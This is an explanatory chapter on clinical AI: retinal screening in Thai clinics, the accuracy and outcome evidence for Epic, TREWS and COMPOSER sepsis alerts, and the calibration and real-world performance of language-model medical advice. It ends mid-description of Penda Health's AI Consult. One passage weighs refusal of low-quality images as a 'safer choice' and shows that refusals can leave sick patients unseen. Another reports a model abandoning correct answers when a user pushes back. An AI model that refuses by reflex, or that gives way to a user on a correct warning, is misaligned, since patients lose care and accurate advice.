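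Schneider and colleagues also treat abstention as a decision that carries a penalty. A model that predicts a quantity should abstain if its expected squared error is greater than this penalty. In a clinic, the penalty includes whatever the patient and staff have to do next.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retinal specialists, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half of the ophthalmologists practice in Bangkok, and most of the patients live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where the other half usually work.

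Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the results took another week or two. Patients could wait up to ten weeks in all. Google's ARDA software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. It had performed as well as eye doctors on stored images, and in 2018 it received the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe.

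In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. Nurses had hoped to learn from its readings and to use them as proof when doctors dismissed the nurses' assessments. "They don't believe us," one said. The software did bring some benefits. Beede told a reporter that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

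The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) explains that the developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold to keep its answers accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, so the rejections reflected clinic conditions as well as difficulties in the patients' eyes.

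Patients whose images the software refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing the refused images, and were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in an image and thought the extra appointment was unnecessary. The software also uploaded each image to a remote server, and in several clinics the internet connection was slow. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

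### When refusing is the safer choice

There was a good reason for the quality threshold, since a patient could lose their sight after a wrong "no disease" result on a blurred image. But a refusal protects patients only if they then reach someone who can examine them.

Suppose 1,000 patients have poor images and 80 of them have serious disease. If the software answers anyway, it detects 60 of the 80 and wrongly flags 100 healthy patients, and 80% of the patients it flags go to the specialist. If it refuses all 1,000 images, only half of the patients go, because nobody has told them that anything is wrong.

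| | Patients who travel | Patients with disease who see a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Software answers | 128 | 48 |
| Software refuses | 500 | 40 |

In this example, refusing low-quality images leads to nearly four times as many journeys but finds less disease. It would find more if over 60% of the refused patients attended. The right threshold for image quality therefore depends on attendance, which varies with distance and income and cannot be measured by tests on stored images.

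Clinics can also reduce refusals without changing the threshold, for example by improving the lighting. After the study, the Google team worked with local staff on new procedures. One idea was to train nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases, and another was to make the model better at handling imperfect images.

### Accuracy in the clinic

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the software's accuracy in this setting in a prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*. They used it to screen 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, and the clinics received its recommendations in real time. As a precaution, regional retina specialists also read every image. The researchers compared the results from the software and the regional specialists with the judgment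 of a separate panel of retina specialists.

| Detecting disease that threatens sight | Software | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of patients without such disease whom it cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The difference in sensitivity is fairly convincing (p = 0.024). Of 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the software would find about 91 and the specialists about 85, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. The system had done well on stored images and also did well in ordinary clinics, unlike the kidney model in Toronto.

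A system can be highly accurate and still refuse many images, and refusing the worst ones probably makes high accuracy easier to achieve. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, swelling at the center of the retina, poor eyesight or an image that the software could not grade. This total combines all four reasons, so it is not the refusal rate, but all four meant another appointment for the patient.

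Accuracy may not carry over to other products or groups of patients. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading* (2025) compared several vendors' systems in a British screening service. All were good at detecting the more serious disease, but they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, depending on the vendor. Within a single vendor's system, this rate differed between population groups by up to 44 percentage points.

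The Thai study had no comparison group of clinics without the software, so it could not show whether more patients got treatment or kept their sight. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call several of the expected advantages "implied but unproven", including that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend follow-up appointments. They also warn that specialist care may not be available for patients the software refers.

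The study's figures suggest that this shortage could be serious. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its patients with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million people. If clinics referred 31.5% of them, the country's ophthalmologists would receive about 850,000 referrals a year, or nearly 570 each.

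## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within days. HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026) cites an official estimate that at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and about 350,000 die. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. *An Easy and Quick Risk-Stratified Early Forewarning Model for Septic Shock* cites research on septic shock, the most severe form, in which 79.9% of patients survived if treatment began within an hour of diagnosis. Each hour of delay was associated with a 7.6% increase in mortality. An hour's delay probably does less harm to patients with milder sepsis.

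No single test confirms sepsis, and early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes. Many American hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Three of these systems differ in many ways that could affect their results. The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose records software many hospitals use. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), and a team at the University of California San Diego developed COMPOSER.

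| | Epic Sepsis Model (version 2) | TREWS | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Risk of sepsis, as a score from 0 to 100 | Risk of having or developing sepsis (within 24 hours in the commercial version) | Onset of sepsis within the next 4 hours |
| What counted as sepsis in a major test | Organ dysfunction, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics | Physicians' judgment after reviewing the records | Organ dysfunction, a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics |
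| When the alert comes | When a score, updated every 15 minutes, passes the hospital's threshold | After a sign of organ dysfunction (in the Johns Hopkins version) | When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose hourly score is above the threshold |
| Who responds | Depends on the hospital | A clinician, who enters an evaluation | A nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor |

### How treatment gives the answer away

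To measure a model's accuracy, researchers must decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Most use an international definition called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function around the same time. Records do not show suspicion directly, so researchers infer it from orders for antibiotics and cultures, which are laboratory tests for bacteria. The label therefore depends partly on what doctors did, so if nobody treats a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having had it and a correct alert counts as a false alarm.

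The timing of the label can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors recognize 30 of them early and order antibiotics a few hours before the patients meet the full definition. They also order antibiotics for 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis. A program that raised an alert after every antibiotic order would detect 60% of the patients with sepsis, hours before the official onset, and 24% of its alerts would be correct. Its AUC would be 0.75. But doctors would already suspect sepsis before each alert, and if researchers counted only the alerts that came before treatment, the program would detect none of the patients with sepsis.

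The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The model's alerts missed about two-thirds of sepsis patients in practice, so these figures are probably AUCs rather than shares of patients detected, and an AUC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing.

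The article concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis rather than its physiological signs. This is probably a large part of the explanation. However, patients whom doctors do not yet suspect of having sepsis are also harder to identify from their vital signs, so a model that ignored doctors' orders would probably lose some accuracy on them too.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

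Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports the results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, with 12% of alerts correct. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them and missed 44, and it would also have flagged about 159 patients without sepsis.

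In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) call this a substantial drop from the performance Epic had reported. They developed a rival system, COMPOSER, but other external validations also found that Epic's model performed poorly.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed several of the criticisms. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs, and each hospital can adjust it with data from its own past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

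Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems. For each system, they found the score that would detect 60% of the patients with sepsis:

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to detect 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Patients with sepsis excluded from the test |
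|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The AUCs are good and match or exceed Epic's figures at three of the four systems. But a threshold of 14 at Michigan gave the same sensitivity as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff far too many alerts. The model did worse at the two systems that consisted only of large academic centers. Their patients more often developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than sepsis that is already developing when a patient arrives.

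The last column reflects a limitation of the model, whose scores in the first hour are unreliable unless the laboratory has already returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, the model detected 60% of the remaining 70% of patients with sepsis, or only about 42% of the total.

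Wong and colleagues also checked whether the model was only detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. They moved the prediction deadline from the official onset to an earlier point, the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model detected sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before these orders. This is good evidence that the new version does more than detect cases doctors already suspect.

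The new version's alerts could still have influenced the sepsis label. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis stayed close to past rates after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the past rates may have included the same effect.

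### Counting patients or counting alerts

Each patient counts once in the table's percentages, as flagged if any of their scores passed the threshold. The typical Michigan patient received 93 scores. A nurse who gets an alert has the narrower question of whether this patient will develop sepsis soon.

When Wong and colleagues evaluated every score separately, only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis in that time, or 21 to 35 with a 12-hour window. Hospitals can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but each remaining alert is no more likely to be correct.

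*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an even bigger difference at another site, where the new version's AUC was 0.86 when measured by hospital stay and 0.62 when measured by individual prediction. At the chosen threshold, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The percentage of patients is useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, but the ratio of false to true alerts is a better guide to how often staff will be interrupted unnecessarily.

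### TREWS and the doctors who responded

TREWS's developers worked with nurses and doctors on its design. In response to doctors' feedback, the developers made the Johns Hopkins version wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This delays some warnings but gives staff a clearer reason to act.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on two years of data from five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The 89% evaluation rate is high, particularly compared with one hospital system using Epic's model, where staff acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

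A companion study in 2022 examined mortality among 6,877 patients with sepsis. TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics, so treatment could not simply have triggered the alerts. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for recorded differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These reductions imply mortality of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without.

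Both groups had TREWS, so the study compared prompt with slower responses, not hospitals with and without the software. The 18% reduction in mortality was relative, but *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an absolute reduction in the group using the algorithm. Healthcare Dive states the comparison correctly and quotes Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, as saying that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted in time.

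Prompt confirmation may also identify patients who were easier to treat. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have typical sepsis, with a fever and an obvious source of infection, and 12% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm the alert for 80% of the typical patients and 40% of the others, and the timing has no effect on anyone's survival:

| | Typical sepsis | Confusing symptoms | Deaths |
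|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 patients, 48 deaths | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 88 of 600 (14.7%) |
| Not confirmed promptly | 100 patients, 12 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths | 72 of 400 (18.0%) |

The difference is 3.3 points, the same as in the real study, although nobody benefited from the alert. The study's adjustments would have removed such a difference if the records showed how confusing the symptoms were, but records often do not. Prompt confirmation may also be more common on wards with more staff or more experienced doctors, where care would be better in other ways. The bias could go the other way if doctors responded fastest to the sickest patients. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that patients do better when clinicians respond quickly, but weak evidence about how many deaths TREWS prevented.

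### Later tests of TREWS

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the commercial version in April 2026. Its summary (FDA, 2026) describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first screened out patients with no signs of infection and organ dysfunction, and physicians then reviewed the rest to decide who had sepsis and when it started. The physicians' labels depend less on treatment orders than labels calculated from records do.

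TREWS flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and wrongly flagged 784 of the 7,499 others. The test's preset target required the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 80%, but the interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The agency cleared the software anyway, based on its overall performance. Of the 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. Flags within 24 hours of onset counted as correct, including some that came after it, so not all correct flags gave an early warning.

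The FDA's 11.7% and the 38% of alerts that Johns Hopkins clinicians confirmed measure different things. The clinicians judged alerts while looking after the patient, and the 38% leaves out alerts that nobody evaluated. The FDA's figure includes every flag, even repeated ones, and each was compared with a later review.

Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that it was using the software at 13 hospitals and would add more. At one hospital, it reported ten times fewer false alerts than with older rule-based tools, 46% more cases identified, and a sevenfold rise in cases flagged before antibiotics. These results measure the quality of the alerts, not patient survival. Cleveland Clinic has invested in Bayesian Health, so it could profit from the software's success.

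### COMPOSER and the unfamiliar patient

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other routine data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed and tested it on records from 515,720 patients at two American healthcare systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). It uses conformal prediction to check how closely a patient's data resemble its training cases. If the data are too unusual, perhaps because someone mistyped a temperature or most laboratory results are missing, it labels the case indeterminate and withholds the alert. Boussina and colleagues cite a 75% reduction in false alarms from this approach.

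Withholding an alert can harm an unusual patient who does have sepsis. In the Thai eye clinics, a refused image at least led to a referral. Unless the hospital's screen marks indeterminate cases, a nurse cannot distinguish a withheld alert from a low-risk result.

The San Diego team spent about six months preparing two emergency departments for COMPOSER. They surveyed nurses, held training sessions, and had physicians review its output while it ran without sending alerts. They sent alerts to nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and open their charts less often than nurses do. Nurses could respond that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

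Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses left 5.9% of alerts unanswered and responded to more than half by promising to notify a doctor. Patients whose nurses made that promise received antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with a given level of illness, the study's model predicted 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics with that promise and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. As with TREWS, however, the nurse's response also reflects how ill the patient looked.

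Boussina and colleagues then compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after. They used a statistical model of earlier trends, seasons and patient characteristics to estimate what would have happened without it.

| | Before | Expected afterward without COMPOSER | Observed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
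| Received the full standard set of sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Transferred to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The estimated benefit is the difference between 11.4% and 9.5%, a relative reduction of 17%, or about 22 lives over five months. More than half of it comes from the model's prediction that mortality would have risen. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points between the two periods (95% confidence interval about −1.1 to 2.7), which could easily be due to chance. Expecting a rise was reasonable, because sepsis is deadlier in winter and most of the later period was winter. But the earlier period included only two winters, both during the pandemic, so the size of the expected rise is uncertain even with the adjustment for COVID-19 infections.

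The changes in treatment also look too small to explain 22 extra survivors. If the rates for timely antibiotics apply to all 1,152 patients, the improvement of 1.8 points means that about 21 more people received them on time. Even if this saved all 21, it would not account for the whole reduction in deaths. Some patients may have received antibiotics sooner within the allowed time, and more received enough fluids, but it would be surprising if these changes had saved so many lives.

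Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers reported no other quality improvement projects during the study, but the training and closer attention to sepsis that came with COMPOSER could by themselves have helped patients, as the forms and feedback did in the Leeds study. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis who received unnecessary antibiotics. The study makes a benefit plausible, but 17% is too uncertain to use as an estimate of its size.

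### Randomized trials

Randomized trials can avoid most of these problems, but few exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured the alerts' effects in practice. One was randomized, and the other two were the TREWS and COMPOSER studies.

Despite its poor accuracy at Michigan, Epic's model had already done well in a small randomized trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one center. For 285 of them, staff saw a sepsis flag and a pharmacist received an automatic message. These patients typically received antibiotics in 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent 24.1 of the first 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.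 Boussina and colleagues describe a trial matching this one as a test of Epic's score, and note that nobody has yet shown the same benefit elsewhere. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so it does not show how much either contributed.

The same review describes a trial of a machine-learning alert with 574 patients at a Thai hospital. The share who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The hospital was already treating patients quickly, so the alert had less room to speed up treatment than in an emergency department where antibiotics typically take three hours.

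*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested paging clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing part of the standard treatment. The share of patients who received all of it rose from 17.1% to 22.7%. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without. With about 1,400 patients, the trial could not rule out a change in mortality of nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, so its result is compatible with the benefit that Boussina and colleagues estimated for COMPOSER. About two-thirds of patients in both groups had no bacteria in any of their cultures, which suggests that treating every suspected case faster would include many patients who do not need it.

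A much larger trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule instead of machine learning. The rule, qSOFA, counts three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Wards at five hospitals switched from hidden to visible alerts at different times, according to Critical Care Reviews. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. According to Critical Care Reviews, even a worthwhile reduction in deaths has to be weighed against complications from antibiotics and the effects of false alarms. The trial took place in Saudi Arabia, so American hospitals with different staffing might not see the same benefit.

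Two non-randomized studies also link alerts to fewer deaths. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in deaths among flagged patients across a group of English hospitals. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study of software that automatically called a hospital's emergency team to deteriorating patients, with or without sepsis. The team was called more often and fewer patients died, but other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

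The San Diego group has since tested feedback to doctors instead of alerts. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, used a language model to assess, soon after treatment, whether the care had met the national standard for sepsis. In this randomized trial of 301 patients, compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The feedback had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days or admissions to intensive care, though the trial was too small to detect a modest effect.

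### The model's share of the benefit

The comparison between Epic's two versions is the best evidence that the choice of model matters. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, with the old version hidden from staff, so differences in staffing cannot explain the result. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. At the same sensitivity, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis was 7% to 14% with the old version and 13% to 26% with the new one. Epic also changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis, and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients, so the improvement is not due to the inference method alone.

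Differences in how often staff respond are harder to explain. A model that raises fewer false alarms gives staff less reason to ignore it, but the number of alerts also depends on the threshold, who receives them, and how long the software stays silent after a response. COMPOSER, for example, raised no further alerts for 8 to 12 hours after a nurse answered one, and another hospital could add the same rule to Epic's model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason for TREWS's better results. This is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their data, definitions and institutional support, and nobody has tested them with the same staff.

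No study isolates how much the inference method contributes to reducing deaths. The relative reductions of about 18% for TREWS and 17% for COMPOSER are not directly comparable, because the TREWS figure compares patients by how quickly clinicians responded and the COMPOSER figure compares two periods. SCREEN's result suggests that an alert can save lives without a sophisticated model, and the pharmacist trial shows that even a model with poor discrimination can speed up treatment when somebody is responsible for acting on its alerts. A more accurate model might do better with the same staff. A hospital that moved from Epic's old version to the new one could expect roughly half as many false alarms for each patient correctly flagged, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

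## Medical advice from language models

The sepsis systems calculate a risk for one condition from routine hospital data. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates advice on almost any illness from a description in ordinary words. It has no built-in list of diseases, no stored prior probabilities and no explicit rule for combining findings.

### Advice without a probability for each disease

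A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns these probabilities from an enormous amount of writing, and its developers then train it further to give answers that people find helpful.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than diseases. If "appendicitis" has a 60% chance of coming next, the other 40% may belong to different diseases or to other words for the same one, such as "an inflamed appendix". *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* contrasts language models with earlier classifiers, which give an explicit probability for each possible answer.

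A user can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and researchers call the reply verbal confidence. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the token probabilities or how often the model is right. Verbal confidence can still be calibrated, but researchers can only establish this by checking answers, and the result applies only to the model, kind of question and way of asking that they tested.

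Even when a model's confidence in a diagnosis is calibrated, the right decision may depend on the probability of a different diagnosis. Suppose a model suggests migraine with 85% confidence. The patient can rest at home if the other 15% is all tension headache, but should go to a hospital if it includes a 5% chance of bleeding in the brain.

A single number also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty, including verbal confidence, on five models, the most advanced being GPT-4.1. Each of its 539 question sets had one version with a single correct answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. The researchers scored how well each measure identified bad answers, where 0 was random guessing and 1 was perfect. Verbal confidence scored 0.61 on the questions with one answer, 0.26 on those with several, and 0.42 on a mix of single-answer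 and vague questions. Patients' first messages are often vague, and the best reply to one like "my stomach hurts" is to ask for more detail.

A model's confidence can be calibrated at each step of a task without being calibrated over the whole sequence, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its diagnosis and 90% confident in its choice of treatment, and both figures are calibrated. Both steps are right for 81% of patients if the two kinds of error are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues also tested models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number.

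Designers can instead combine a language model with an explicit probability model. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) describes an Infermedica product in which a language model talks to the patient and a Bayesian program does the reasoning. This restores a probability for each condition, but the result still depends on how well the system turns the patient's words into findings.

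### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical education, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Correct answers | Expected calibration error, in percentage points |
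|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The specialty mattered even more than the model. Averaged over the six models, the error was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for questions about social and preventive medicine.

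Calibration error has two limitations as a measure. First, with only 100 questions per specialty, some of the error is due to chance. A model that always stated 89% confidence and had exactly an 89% chance of being right would typically show an error of about 2.5 points. Second, a model can have a low error even if its confidence does not help a doctor spot its wrong answers. The model in this example would look very well calibrated, but it would state the same confidence whether it was right or wrong.

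In some older models, stated confidence had little relation to accuracy. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three of them on X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o's average confidence was higher when it was wrong (65) than when it was right (56). The models could barely detect fractures, so this was a hard test of their self-assessment. But *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models of the same period on explaining radiology to patients, and also found almost no correlation between stated certainty and accuracy.

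Newer models do better on the whole. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares them by Brier score, for which lower is better and a constant answer of 50% would usually score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the comparison. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so part of the larger models' advantage may come from answering more questions correctly rather than from more reliable confidence estimates.

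*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) is more skeptical. It cites tests of seven leading models in which verbal confidence failed a validity standard every time, and research suggesting that models contain better information about their own reliability than their stated confidence conveys. The disagreement may be partly due to the use of different measures. A model that is usually right and usually confident can get a good Brier score even if its confidence hardly differs between its right and wrong answers.

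Models can also lose confidence in an answer when a user challenges it. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all tended to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely prone to changing its answer when the user contradicted it. A frightened patient who insisted that a headache was nothing serious might lead such a model to withdraw a correct warning.

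For the larger models of 2025 and 2026, then, stated confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is correct when the question has one right answer. However, these tests use complete questions, which patients seldom ask.

### The Oxford study

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 online participants, chosen to represent the UK adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, each giving the patient's symptoms, medical history and details of their life. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating it at home. The researchers assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which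 was mostly a search engine.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports the results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the people using models. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people using search tools identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically meaningful advantage.

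Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that "the problem was interaction with people", which fits the results for diagnosis better than those for choice of action. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 60 percentage points once a person was involved. But the models chose the wrong action 44% of the time even with the full scenario, and adding a person lowered accuracy by only another 12 points. The models' own judgment was therefore the larger weakness in choosing an action, and patients usually need to know whether to go to a hospital more urgently than they need to know the name of the disease.

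The researchers examined about 30 conversations closely. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that in about half of those that went wrong, the user had left out important information. With so few conversations, the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. In other conversations, the model gave misleading information, or a mixture of good and bad suggestions that the user could not tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

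Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants whose scenario was bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so the descriptions differed in more than wording. But a doctor would probably have asked the second participant how quickly the pain began, and GPT-4o did not.

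Although real people took part, the study was an offline evaluation because nobody was ill or acted on the advice. People with a real pain might do better than the participants because they can describe it from experience and answer questions that a written scenario does not cover. They might also do worse if frightened or confused.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, rather than physicians. In 2024 Penda gave the clinical officers a language model that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda redesigned it to run in the background.

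*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the new version, called AI Consult. Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a color. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

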